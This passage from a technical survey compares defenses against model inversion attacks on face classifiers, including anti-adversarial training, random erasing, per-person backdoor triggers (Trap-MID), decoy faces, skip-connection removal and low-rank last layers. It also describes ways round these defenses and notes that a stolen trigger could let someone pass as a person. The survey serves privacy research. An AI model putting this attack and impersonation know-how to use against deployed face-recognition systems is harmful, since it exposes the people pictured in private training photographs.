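Like most face classifiers, the network $T$ starts from weights learned on public data. TL-DMI splits it into an early part $E$ and a late part $C$, with $T = C \circ E$, then freezes $E$ and trains only $C$ on the private photographs. The only new setting is where to split the network. The public dataset can be general, such as ImageNet, or closer to the private photographs, as long as it contains none of the same people. Ho and colleagues found that a less similar public dataset can give better protection.

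They hypothesize that a network holds less private information when fewer of its weights are trained on private data. To explain why the early layers should be the frozen ones, they used Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a loss is to small changes in each weight. They computed it on a conventionally trained classifier for two losses and averaged it within each layer. For the classification loss, the last several layers mattered most. The inversion loss was the distance, in the classifier's own feature space, between a reconstruction and the average of the target's real photographs. The first few layers were important for this loss, so freezing them should reduce the attack's success more than the classifier's accuracy.

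This evidence is suggestive, but a layer can matter for reconstruction without storing anything private. The first layers of an image network, for example, mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in any set of photographs, yet every reconstruction depends on these layers. A more direct comparison of networks with the same test accuracy supports the defense, since attacks were less accurate against those with fewer weights trained on private data.

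The number of layers TL-DMI freezes can have a large effect on both attack accuracy and test accuracy. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested it on a ResNet-152 classifier of CelebA faces. Without a defense, PPA's attack accuracy was 49.7% and the classifier's test accuracy was 83.8%. Freezing the usual six layers lowered these to 8.0% and 68.8%, while freezing five lowered them to 28.1% and 81.4%.

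TL-DMI also assumes that the pre-training data isn't sensitive. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* that this assumption can be wrong. A hospital that pre-trained on its own older scans and froze those layers would protect only the patients in its newer scans.

### Does less information mean less leakage?

The papers that introduced MID, BiDO and TL-DMI give roughly the same explanation for their defenses: an attacker can recover less from a network that holds less information about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested this explanation with three experiments on white-box attacks against high-resolution face classifiers.

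They began by measuring HSIC in finished networks, using the original BiDO code. If the explanation were right, the networks that resist inversion should have lower values. These are the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, with HSIC measured between the images and the outputs of the network's first and last main blocks:

| Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy (PPA) | HSIC, first block | HSIC, last block |
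|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| BiDO, standard settings | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, adjusted to lower HSIC | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2 | 71.8 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.6 |

TL-DMI protects best in this table, but its HSIC is almost the same as with no defense. Standard BiDO, which penalises HSIC directly, had slightly higher HSIC than the undefended network. Torp and colleagues looked for settings at which BiDO does lower HSIC. Removing the label reward and making the input penalty fifty times weaker brought HSIC close to zero in the first two blocks and down to 9.3 in the third, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

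HSIC stayed high in the last block, the one closest to the output, but this doesn't support the old explanation because the values there don't track protection either. MID has the lowest value in the table and leaks twice as much as TL-DMI. The experiment is strong evidence against HSIC as an explanation of these defenses, but weaker evidence against explanations based on other measures of information, because HSIC is only one measure of dependence and the code only estimates it.

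Torp and colleagues next tested the opposite extreme, a network that memorises as much as possible. They shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each class became a random mixture of people. A network can learn such labels only by memorising each photograph, and this one reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set and 0.1% on new photographs. PPA failed against it. The average FaceNet distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in the class was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a network trained with the correct labels.

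This shows that memorisation alone doesn't make a network vulnerable to PPA, but the test is limited because PPA looks for features that the photographs in a class share, and photographs of a random mixture of people share almost none. The memorised photographs might still be vulnerable to an attack that targets single images. The result does fit the idea that, in the usual kind of inversion, the danger comes from what a network learns about a person in general.

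In the third experiment, the network never saw most of each image. Torp and colleagues made a mask in several steps:

1. They put an extra layer in front of a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a learned weight.
2. They trained it with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful pixels towards zero, and dropped every pixel position whose weight fell below a threshold.
3. They discarded that classifier, kept the surviving positions as a fixed mask, and trained a new classifier on photographs in which all the other pixels were blank.

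For ResNet-152, the mask deleted 97.8% of the pixels, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176. The new classifier still reached 91.0% test accuracy, and PPA succeeded against it 59.2% of the time. For a fair comparison, Torp and colleagues stopped training an undefended network early, at 91.7% test accuracy. PPA succeeded against that network 63.4% of the time, so blanking nearly the whole image lowered the attack's success rate by only about four percentage points. The stronger IF-GMI attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with the mask and 88.6% without it.

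The attacker can recover unseen parts of a face because the image prior fills them in. The search finds a realistic face that matches the target at the surviving positions, and a face that matches at 1,100 well-chosen points probably resembles the right person elsewhere too. Several recent mathematical privacy guarantees don't cover this attack, because they set a minimum error only for *unbiased* estimates of the training data, meaning estimates that are right on average without outside knowledge. A generator trained on faces supplies that outside knowledge, so the attacker can recover deleted pixels even though the guaranteed minimum error for them is infinite, the strongest guarantee possible.

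The mask removed 97.8% of the pixels but little of the information about who is in the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are highly correlated, and the procedure kept the ones that were useful for telling people apart. By Fano's inequality, the classifier's output must carry at least 7.8 bits about identity at 91% accuracy, compared with 8.2 bits at 94%. The experiment shows that a network can leak parts of a face it hasn't seen, but not that it can leak a face while holding almost no information about it.

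### Features that people cannot see

The type of information might explain why these defenses work if the amount doesn't. Torp and colleagues take their explanation from research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these changes work because classifiers rely partly on non-robust features. These patterns help predict the class, even in new photographs, but people can't see them and tiny changes destroy them.

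A network that identifies people by non-robust features can be accurate and still give an attacker little help in reconstructing their faces. If the target person's score depends on the shape of the eyes and jaw, the attacker's search has to reproduce those shapes, but if it depends on faint textures, the search can raise the score by adjusting textures, and the resulting face may look like anyone. The classifier still carries the 8.2 bits needed to identify people, but in a form that doesn't help the attacker produce a recognisable picture.

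This gives a prediction that researchers can test: the defenses that protect best should also be the easiest to fool with tiny changes. Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker picks the worst change within a set limit. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. At its usual limit, about eight brightness steps per colour value in an ordinary 8-bit image, nearly every network scored zero, so they repeated the test with much smaller limits. On a scale where the full brightness range is 1, these are the results for FaceScrub and ResNet-152:

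| Network | Attack accuracy (PPA) | Robust accuracy, limit 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

At the 0.0005 limit, the order is exactly as predicted. Torp and colleagues also ran a regression on 18 networks of these four kinds, across two datasets and two architectures. Robust accuracy at three small limits accounted for about 94% of the variation in PPA's attack accuracy, and adding ordinary test accuracy didn't improve the fit. This suggests that robustness may also partly explain why more accurate models leak more.

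The regression used only eighteen networks, many of them closely related. The same regression model accounted for only about 65% of the variation under IF-GMI. In the raw numbers for CelebA, the MID networks withstood adversarial changes of 0.0025 better than the undefended ones, perhaps because MID's random layer makes such changes harder to find. The relationship was much looser for defenses that disrupt the attacker's gradients, as Torp and colleagues had predicted. Because the result is a correlation, it also doesn't establish whether the fragile features cause the privacy or merely accompany it.

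### Training towards fragile features

To test for a cause, Torp and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately increases a network's reliance on non-robust features, and checked whether privacy followed. They call it anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), because it reverses a well-known way of making classifiers robust. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer alters a photograph of one person so that the network mistakes it for someone else, then trains the network to give the original name anyway. The network learns to ignore the alteration. AT-AT trains it to ignore the visible face and follow the alteration:

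$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y')\right], \qquad y' \neq y$$

The weights are $\theta$, $y$ is the person in photograph $x$, $y'$ is a different person, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations below a size limit. Each training step works like this:

1. Training draws a photograph $x$ of person $y$ and picks another person $y'$ at random.
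2. It computes a very faint alteration $\delta$ that pushes the current network towards the answer $y'$. This takes three to five small gradient steps.
3. It updates the weights so that the network answers $y$ for the original photograph and $y'$ for the altered one.

To a human, $x+\delta$ still looks like person $y$. The only evidence for $y'$ is the alteration, so the update makes the network rely more on patterns like $\delta$ than on visible features. The objective keeps the ordinary loss because a network can't learn to recognise hundreds of faces accurately from non-robust features alone. AT-AT networks therefore still learn some visible features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these and non-robust ones.

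Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to AT-AT with $\lambda = 0.04$ and five to ordinary training ($\lambda = 0$). PPA's attack accuracy was 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against the AT-AT networks. Because the assignment was random and the two groups differed only in the AT-AT term, that term must have caused the drop.

AT-AT also did better than the defenses that aim to reduce information. These are attack accuracies against ResNet-152, with the five-layer version of TL-DMI on CelebA because of its much better test accuracy:

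| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | PPA | IF-GMI | PPDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| FaceScrub, TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 42.0% | 14.2% |
| FaceScrub, AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CelebA, undefended | 83.8% | 49.7% | 79.3% | 55.9% |
| CelebA, TL-DMI | 81.4% | 28.1% | 66.1% | 31.9% |
| CelebA, AT-AT | 81.9% | 4.9% | 18.8% | 2.3% |

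The feature distances agree with the attack accuracies. Under PPA on FaceScrub, reconstructions from the AT-AT network were on average 1.22 from the nearest real photograph, almost as far as those from the network with shuffled labels. The exact value of $\lambda$ hardly mattered. At a quarter of the usual value, attack accuracy was still only 9.9%, and much larger values mainly lowered test accuracy.

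Non-robust features can therefore produce privacy, at least against these attacks. It is less certain that they are why MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work, because the evidence for those defenses is still the correlation across 18 networks. No experiment has randomly assigned TL-DMI and then held its reliance on non-robust features fixed. Torp and colleagues suggest that the private information Ho and colleagues tried to keep out of the network may have unknowingly involved these same features. If so, the two explanations are closer than the title of the 2026 paper implies, because "less private information" would be a loose description of "fewer visible features".

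The conclusion also rests only on attacks that follow the target model's gradients (PPA, IF-GMI and PPDG), because Torp and colleagues left black-box and label-only attacks out of their experiments. The network still learns some visible features from AT-AT's ordinary loss, so an attacker who changed the search to look for those might recover more. Torp and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they leave open whether anything similar holds for language models or image generators, from which attackers often extract memorised examples word for word or pixel for pixel.

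AT-AT makes a network more fragile. With changes of at most 0.00001, the undefended FaceScrub network kept 96.0% robust accuracy and the AT-AT network 11.9%. Those changes are tiny, since one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, roughly 400 times larger. At the standard limit of eight steps, both networks score zero, so anyone who can alter images that much can already fool the undefended one. The fragility may matter more in everyday use. The test accuracies come from clean photographs, and a classifier that relies on such faint patterns could do worse on noisy or heavily compressed images.

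AT-AT training is also less stable. Accuracy sometimes dropped sharply in the later stages as the networks came to rely on non-robust features, so Torp and colleagues saved copies whenever validation accuracy was high enough, such as over 90% on FaceScrub. The extra computation is moderate by the standards of adversarial training. A ResNet-18 on CelebA took 2.1 hours to train, compared with 3.1 hours for ordinary adversarial training.

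## Changing the training images: erasure, triggers and decoys

A defender can also alter the training photographs or add new examples to the training set, while the classifier still has to name the same people. Researchers call such defenses data-centric. MIDRE blanks out part of every training photograph, so that the network has less of each face to learn from. Trap-MID and NetGuard plant false targets, so that the attacker's search finds a high-scoring image of the wrong face.

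### Erasing part of every photograph

Random erasing is an old technique for making classifiers handle obstructed views, such as a face behind a scarf. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) turned it into a defense against inversion, called MIDRE. Each time a photograph is used in training, MIDRE overwrites the pixels in a new region, with a random position and a random area between set limits, but keeps the label. Erasing 40% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, removes as much as a square about 142 pixels wide. MIDRE erases pixels only during training, so the deployed classifier works on whole photographs.

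A pixel-deletion experiment by Torp and colleagues casts doubt on the natural explanation for MIDRE's protection, which is that the network has less private information to leak. They trained a classifier with 97.8% of every photograph blanked out, and it was almost as easy to invert as an undefended one with about the same test accuracy. MIDRE removes much less of each image, and because the erased region moves, nearly every part of every face eventually reaches the network.

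A mismatch between features is a better explanation. The network learns to associate a person with the features of incomplete photographs, so an attacker searching for a high-scoring face tends to find complete faces with similar features. Complete photographs of the real person produce somewhat different features. These still fall on the right side of the class boundary, so the classifier names the person correctly, but the attacker's reconstruction doesn't match the person's ordinary appearance. A fixed mask probably doesn't create this mismatch, because the classifier receives the same pixel positions in training and in use.

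Erasing larger areas gives more protection but lowers test accuracy more. Tran and colleagues report large falls in attack accuracy with a moderate loss of test accuracy, and in some set-ups no loss. The no-loss results need some care because the paper gives two test accuracies for an undefended ResNet-18 on FaceScrub, 94.2% and 97.7%, and whether erasing seems to improve the classifier depends on which one is used as the baseline. The 3.5-point difference is larger than the accuracy a ResNet-152 loses with either BiDO or AT-AT on the same dataset.

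Tran and colleagues also tested the case where the attacker knows about the erasing. Such an attacker could erase random patches of each candidate face before scoring it. The candidates would then resemble the training photographs, and the gap between their features might close.

### A trigger for every person

*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) is based on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network's training so that it behaves normally unless an input contains a secret pattern, called a trigger, which forces a chosen answer. Liu and Chen install one such backdoor for each person the classifier can identify. The classifier labels any photograph containing Alice's trigger as "Alice". An attacker who wants an image that scores as Alice can either reproduce her face or add her trigger to any realistic face.

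Trap-MID blends the trigger $k_y$ for person $y$ into a photograph $X$ like this:

$$\Pi_y(X) = (1-\alpha)X + \alpha k_y$$

The trigger is an image of the same size as the photograph. The usual blend ratio $\alpha$ is 0.02, so no pixel changes by more than 2% of the brightness range, or about five steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The classifier $f$ then trains on clean and triggered photographs together:

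$$\min_\theta \; (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T(X)), Y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T(\Pi_{y}(X))), y)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. In the right-hand term, $y$ is a person picked at random, regardless of who the photograph shows. The weight $\beta$ is usually 0.2. $T$ is a random mix of crops, flips and rotations. These matter because backdoors tend to fail when the image shifts, and inversion attacks often crop or shift their candidate images.

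The triggers start as random noise and improve during training. For each batch of photographs, Trap-MID makes three updates:

1. A discriminator learns to tell triggered photographs from clean ones.
2. The triggers change slightly, to make them harder for the discriminator to detect while they still produce the intended name.
3. The classifier takes a training step on the loss above.

Liu and Chen set up the protected classifiers so that the triggers work more than 99% of the time.

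### Why the search settles on the trigger

Liu and Chen prove a result about when triggered images do better than private ones on the attacker's two criteria, a high score and realism, taken together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X)\mid Y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(X\mid Y)\big] + (\delta - \epsilon)$$

Here $p_f(x\mid y)$ measures how plausible image $x$ is as a picture of person $y$, given the classifier's score and the image's realism. The expectation on the left is over triggered photographs of anyone, and the one on the right is over real photographs of person $y$. $\delta$ is how much more confident the classifier is about the triggered photographs, on a log scale, and $\epsilon$ is the average realism a photograph loses when a trigger is added. If $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the triggered images are more plausible on average.

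That leaves little room for a visible trigger. Log-confidence can't rise above zero, so $\delta$ can't exceed the classifier's average loss on real photographs. If its typical confidence in the right person is 0.9, that loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and the trigger must reduce realism by less than that. The theorem also compares averages, while an attacker searches for the best image. Liu and Chen don't claim it guarantees protection.

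Their experiments support the emphasis on realism. PLG-MI is a white-box attack that trains a generator with a separate region for each person, and it was the strongest attack they used. These are its results against a VGG-16 classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, with images of 64 by 64 pixels:

| Trigger | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy (PLG-MI) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Five small squares | 81.9% | 90.9% |
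| Fixed noise over the whole image | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Noise adjusted to suit the classifier only | 83.4% | 89.4% |
| Noise adjusted to suit the classifier and fool the discriminator | 81.4% | 6.2% |

The square patches come from an earlier defense that used trapdoors to catch adversarial examples, and they do almost nothing against model inversion. Trigger strength shows the same sharp threshold. PLG-MI succeeded 93.9% of the time at a blend ratio of 0.05 and 1.9% of the time at 0.03. Several of these figures come from a single trained network, but the gaps are far too large to be ordinary variation between attack attempts.

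Liu and Chen also checked whether the attacker was finding triggers. They averaged the network's internal features over triggered photographs of each class and looked for the same features in the reconstructions. This detector, set to flag 5% of clean photographs by mistake, flagged 78.7% of PLG-MI's reconstructions. In another test, they generated 30,000 images from PLG-MI's generator and found the nearest real photograph to each. Against an undefended network, that photograph was a private one 76.6% of the time. Against Trap-MID, the share was 29.7%, close to the 26.5% for a generator with no access to the target model.

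### How well the trap holds

On the same VGG-16 classifier, Liu and Chen compared Trap-MID with MID, BiDO and negative label smoothing. The last column gives the lowest attack accuracy that any of those three achieved:

| Attack | No defense | Trap-MID | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI (from *The Secret Revealer*) | 14.3% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 9.2% | 32.5% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 6.2% | 89.2% |
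| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 61.3% | 63.6% |

PLG-MI is the strongest attack on the undefended network but does worse than KED-MI against Trap-MID. Liu and Chen think PLG-MI learns each person's trigger especially well because it uses a separate region for each person. Consistent with its low attack accuracy, the average FaceNet distance from a PLG-MI reconstruction to the nearest private photograph rose from 0.61 to 1.38.

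LOMMA can get around the trap by training copies of the target model on the target's outputs for public images, then attacking the copies along with the original. Because the public images contain no triggers, the copies learn what people look like without learning the trapdoors very well. Adding negative label smoothing to Trap-MID cut the attack accuracy of LOMMA with KED-MI from 61.3% to 42.5%, but test accuracy fell to 77.1%. An attacker who knows only that trapdoors exist can do even better by steering PLG-MI towards the features of ordinary public faces, which raised its accuracy against Trap-MID from 6% to 74%.

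The protection also varies from one training run to the next, because the triggers start from random noise. Across five runs, KED-MI's attack accuracy averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and it reached 23.8% against the least protected network. A company that trains and releases one classifier should therefore test attacks on that classifier before relying on the average.

On larger images attacked with PPA, the defense's effectiveness depends heavily on its settings. On CelebA, Liu and Chen's default settings reduced attack accuracy against a ResNet-152 only from 80.6% to 65.9%. They then raised $\beta$ to 0.5 and chose the faintest trigger the network could still detect, with a blend ratio of 0.007. Attack accuracy dropped to 0.25%, and test accuracy was 83.8%, three points below the undefended network's.

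Torp and colleagues later retested Trap-MID with its published code and parameters, and got much weaker protection:

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy, undefended / Trap-MID | PPA, undefended / Trap-MID | IF-GMI, undefended / Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 95.8% / 92.6% | 88.2% / 40.1% | 98.7% / 61.8% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 95.0% / 92.8% | 90.1% / 73.5% | 98.3% / 91.8% |
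| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 83.8% / 84.8% | 49.7% / 33.0% | 79.3% / 41.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 85.9% / 83.0% | 63.4% / 44.2% | 91.3% / 67.0% |

The lack of tuning for each network probably explains much of the difference from the 0.25% result. But a defense that needs tuning against a known attack is harder to trust against an unknown one.

Torp and colleagues group Trap-MID with defenses that suppress the attacker's gradients, but Liu and Chen's tests with the label-only attack BREP-MI suggest that it does more. BREP-MI has to start with an image that the target model already labels as the right person. Against an undefended network, it found starting images for all 1,000 people in 553 rounds of random sampling. Against Trap-MID, it had found them for only 942 people after 820,000 rounds. In an easier test, where the attacker could target any 300 people, attack accuracy fell from 65% to zero.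 Gradient suppression can't explain these results, because BREP-MI doesn't use the target model's gradients.

Like AT-AT, Trap-MID trains a network to follow a faint pattern instead of the visible face, but it keeps one pattern per person, while AT-AT computes a new one at every step. Both defenses leave the network vulnerable to very small adversarial changes. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 with Trap-MID kept none of its accuracy under changes of at most 0.0005, while the undefended network kept 89.9%. A person's Trap-MID trigger also works on almost any photograph, so someone who recovers it from stolen weights could pass as that person wherever the system accepts uploaded images. Slightly larger changes easily fool undefended classifiers too, but the attacker normally has to compute a change for each photograph.

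Liu and Chen suggest that triggers could also be visible and natural, such as a green shirt that makes the classifier name a particular person. The attacker would then waste effort on shirt colours. This would be a bad idea for a system that controls a door, because anyone could put on a green shirt and be identified as that person.

### Decoy faces

The false target can also be someone else's face. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *NetGuard*, proposed this for companies that offer a classifier through a web interface, and developed it further in *A GAN-Based Defense Framework Against Model Inversion Attacks* (2023). Liu and Chen describe the method as a rehearsal of the attack:

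1. The defender trains an extra classifier on a public dataset of other people, which supplies the decoy.
2. The defender runs an inversion attack on both classifiers. This produces imitations of the protected person and imitations of the decoy.
3. The defender fine-tunes the private classifier to reject the imitations of the protected person and to accept the imitations of the decoy under the protected person's name.

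The fine-tuning therefore balances the usual accuracy on real photographs, a high loss on the protected person's imitations, and a low loss on the decoy's. To limit the damage to accuracy, Gong and colleagues also use continual learning, a set of methods for updating a network without losing what it has already learned.

Two of these goals conflict, because the classifier has to accept real photographs of the protected person while rejecting good imitations of them, and the imitations look more like the photographs as the rehearsed attack improves. The network may learn to tell them apart by the quirks of the defender's generator, in which case an attacker with a different generator might avoid the trap.

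Gong and colleagues tested the defense against four attacks, using three face datasets (CelebA, VGG-Face and VGG-Face2). They report that it outperformed earlier defenses and gave strong protection against black-box attackers. NetGuard is a counterexample to the rule that training-time defenses are for white-box attackers, because its designers changed the training to protect a service that customers can only query.

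Liu and Chen point out that the decoy may make the protected classifier confidently identify an unrelated member of the public as the protected person. In a staff-recognition system, this mistake could let a stranger in.

Data-Centric Defense (Chen and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require the defender to simulate an attack. It labels photographs of unrelated people as the protected person, so that they act as decoys, and deliberately mislabels a small share of the private photographs. Training also makes the loss flat around the decoys and steep around the real photographs, which should make the decoys easier for a gradient search to reach. Liu and Chen left both decoy defenses out of their experiments because the code wasn't available, so their results don't show which kind of false target works best.

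The practical costs differ more clearly:

| Defense | Extra data | Extra work in training | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDRE | None | Overwriting part of each image | All |
| Trap-MID | None | Training time rises from 15 to 75 minutes for a VGG-16 | All |
| NetGuard | A public dataset | An extra classifier, simulated attacks and fine-tuning | One |
| Data-Centric Defense | Photographs of unrelated people | Four times as many images for each protected person | A few |

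All four defenses change the classifier's weights, so they apply to both white-box and black-box attackers, but a defender can't add any of them to a finished classifier as a filter. NetGuard comes closest to this because it fine-tunes the classifier, but protecting a whole workforce would mean repeating the procedure for every employee.

### Replacing the private images

Zhou and colleagues' principles for defense include a more drastic option, training on synthetic data that imitates the private images without revealing them. A synthetic training set can leave out incidental details, such as the room behind an employee or the clothes they wore. Removing or blurring those details in the real photographs has much the same effect.

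Neither step solves the main problem for a classifier that has to recognise particular people. Synthetic pictures of Alice must look enough like her for the network to recognise the real Alice, so they share the features that an inversion attack recovers. Synthetic faces make more sense when the task doesn't depend on identity, such as estimating age, because the defender can use faces that belong to nobody. The defender also needs to check the generator, which may reproduce the private photographs if it was trained on them.

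## Network structure, label smoothing and model confidence

A defender can also train a classifier whose scores and gradients guide the attacker's search poorly. RoLSS and LoFt do this by changing the network's structure, and negative label smoothing does it by changing the labels. As a side effect, negative label smoothing, BiDO and MIDRE all make the classifier very confident about strangers' faces. This overconfidence seems to explain part of the protection, but an attacker with the weights can probably reverse some of it. The overconfidence also makes the classifier worse at rejecting people it doesn't know. Mixup, a standard training technique, gives similar protection without the overconfidence, at least against the usual attacks.

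### Removing skip connections

Deep networks are hard to train because gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through many layers. Most modern image networks avoid this with skip connections, which typically add a block's input to its output. An inversion attack sends gradients back through the same network, so skip connections might help attackers too. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*.

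A block with a skip connection turns its input $z_i$ into

$$z_{i+1} = g_i(z_i) + k\,z_i$$

Here $g_i$ stands for the block's own layers and $k$ is the strength of the skip connection, which is 1 in an ordinary network. The attacker's gradient passes back through the block like this:

$$\nabla_i = k\,\nabla_{i+1} + J_i^{\top}\,\nabla_{i+1}$$

$\nabla_i$ and $\nabla_{i+1}$ are the gradients at the block's input and output, and the matrix $J_i$ contains the partial derivatives of $g_i$. The term with $k$ passes the gradient back without sending it through the block's layers. When $k$ is zero, this term disappears and the whole gradient goes through the layers.

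ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of image network, have four stages of similar blocks. Koh and colleagues removed the skip connections from one stage at a time and retrained the network. They left out stage three because removing its skip connections made the classifier much too inaccurate. Removing them from the last stage usually weakened the attack most, probably because the attacker's gradient passes through that stage first. RoLSS, short for "removal of last stage skip-connection", therefore changes only that stage.

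Because less accurate models leak less, Koh and colleagues also compared networks at the same test accuracy. RoLSS still lowered PPA's attack accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points on ResNets and 30 to 35 on DenseNets, whose skip connections append the input to the output instead of adding it.

The cost in test accuracy varies much more. Koh and colleagues also tried weakening the connections instead of removing them, with $k = 0.2$ for ResNets and 0.01 for DenseNets. Each cell gives test accuracy, then attack accuracy under PPA on FaceScrub:

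| Network | No defense | Removed (RoLSS) | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 94.9% / 83.0% | 92.4% / 58.7% | 93.8% / 71.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4% / 86.5% | 93.0% / 65.0% | 93.8% / 70.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.9% / 74.9% | 87.7% / 20.7% | 93.8% / 74.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.3% / 77.2% | 72.1% / 6.8% | 93.0% / 61.0% |

On ResNets, RoLSS lowers test accuracy by two or three points, and the attack still succeeds most of the time. On DenseNet-169, it nearly stops the attack but destroys the classifier's accuracy. Weakening the skip connections instead of removing them restores most of the accuracy, though on DenseNet-161 it also restores nearly all of the leakage. ResNets can also lose much more accuracy on a harder dataset. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, RoLSS cut a ResNet-152's test accuracy on CelebA from 84.5% to 53.7%.

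Against a ResNet-101 with RoLSS, PPA still found images with scores close to 1, much as it did against the ordinary network. This doesn't quite fit the original idea that weaker gradients would stall the search. However, more of those images were false positives, which the target model assigned to the right person but the evaluator did not. A high score was therefore less likely to mean a good likeness.

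### A narrow last layer

LoFt limits how many numbers the classifier can use to tell people apart. A ResNet-152 normally summarises each photograph in 2,048 features, and its last layer turns these into a score for every person. LoFt reduces these features to a few dozen numbers before computing the scores.

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Rank Matters*, justify this with a quantity they call the ideal inversion error. It is the smallest average error possible for an attacker who knows the model and the data distribution, and who tries to reconstruct an input $x$ from the model's output:

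$$\mathrm{IIE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 \;\big|\; f(x)=y\,\big]\Big]$$

For a single linear layer $f(x) = Wx$ with $m$ inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, the error has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{IIE}(f) = m - \mathrm{rank}(W)$$

The rank of $W$ is the number of independent directions in which the output depends on the input. The output determines $x$ exactly along those directions and contains no information about $x$ along the others. The best guess along each of the others is the average, which has an expected squared error of one.

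When a ResNet-152 classifies 530 people, its last layer has a rank of at most 530, so the formula gives an error of at least $2{,}048 - 530 = 1{,}518$. Compressing the features to 50 numbers raises this minimum to 1,998.

The theorem is a weak guide to real attacks. It concerns the features of one photograph for which the attacker already has the model's output, while an attacker using a method like PPA has no such output and is looking for any good likeness of the person. The theorem also treats the features as independent, but in a real face an attacker may be able to guess the hidden features from the visible ones.

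The experiments are more persuasive. Yu and colleagues first took a trained face classifier and deleted the weakest components of its last layer. Test accuracy fell slowly and attack accuracy fell quickly, but by the time 35 components were left, test accuracy was below 93%. They then built the limit into training by splitting the last layer in two. One part compresses the features to $r$ numbers and the other computes the scores from them. These are the results for small images of FaceScrub faces under IF-GMI, where the undefended classifier has 98.2% test accuracy and 82.2% attack accuracy:

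| Compressed size $r$ | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy (IF-GMI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 97.1% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 98.6% | 48.2% |
| 512 | 98.6% | 77.8% |

Twenty or thirty numbers are enough to tell 530 people apart, and the next few hundred mostly help the attacker.

LoFt also puts a tanh function between the two parts. Tanh maps any number to between $-1$ and 1, and its slope is $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, which is already below 0.01 at $x = 3$, so gradients that pass through it tend to vanish. On full-sized images, with a classifier pre-trained on faces, the IF-GMI attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with no defense, 82.0% with compression alone and 64.6% with compression and tanh. About half the protection came from the tanh, and that half may fail against attackers who don't rely on gradients or who replace the tanh.

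Yu and colleagues also report that LoFt makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which seems to contradict the link Torp and colleagues found between privacy and fragility. But three of the four attacks in this test use gradients, so the tanh may have hindered those attacks as well as the inversion.

### Positive and negative label smoothing

Label smoothing normally serves to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. The usual label $y$ for a photograph is a list with a 1 for the right person and a 0 for everyone else. Smoothing replaces it with

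$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a positive $\alpha$, everyone gets a small share of the label. With a negative $\alpha$, the right person gets more than 1 and everyone else gets slightly less than zero. For FaceScrub's 530 people, the values are:

| Smoothing factor $\alpha$ | Value for the right person | Value for each other person |
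|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9002 | 0.00019 |
| −0.05 | 1.0499 | −0.000094 |

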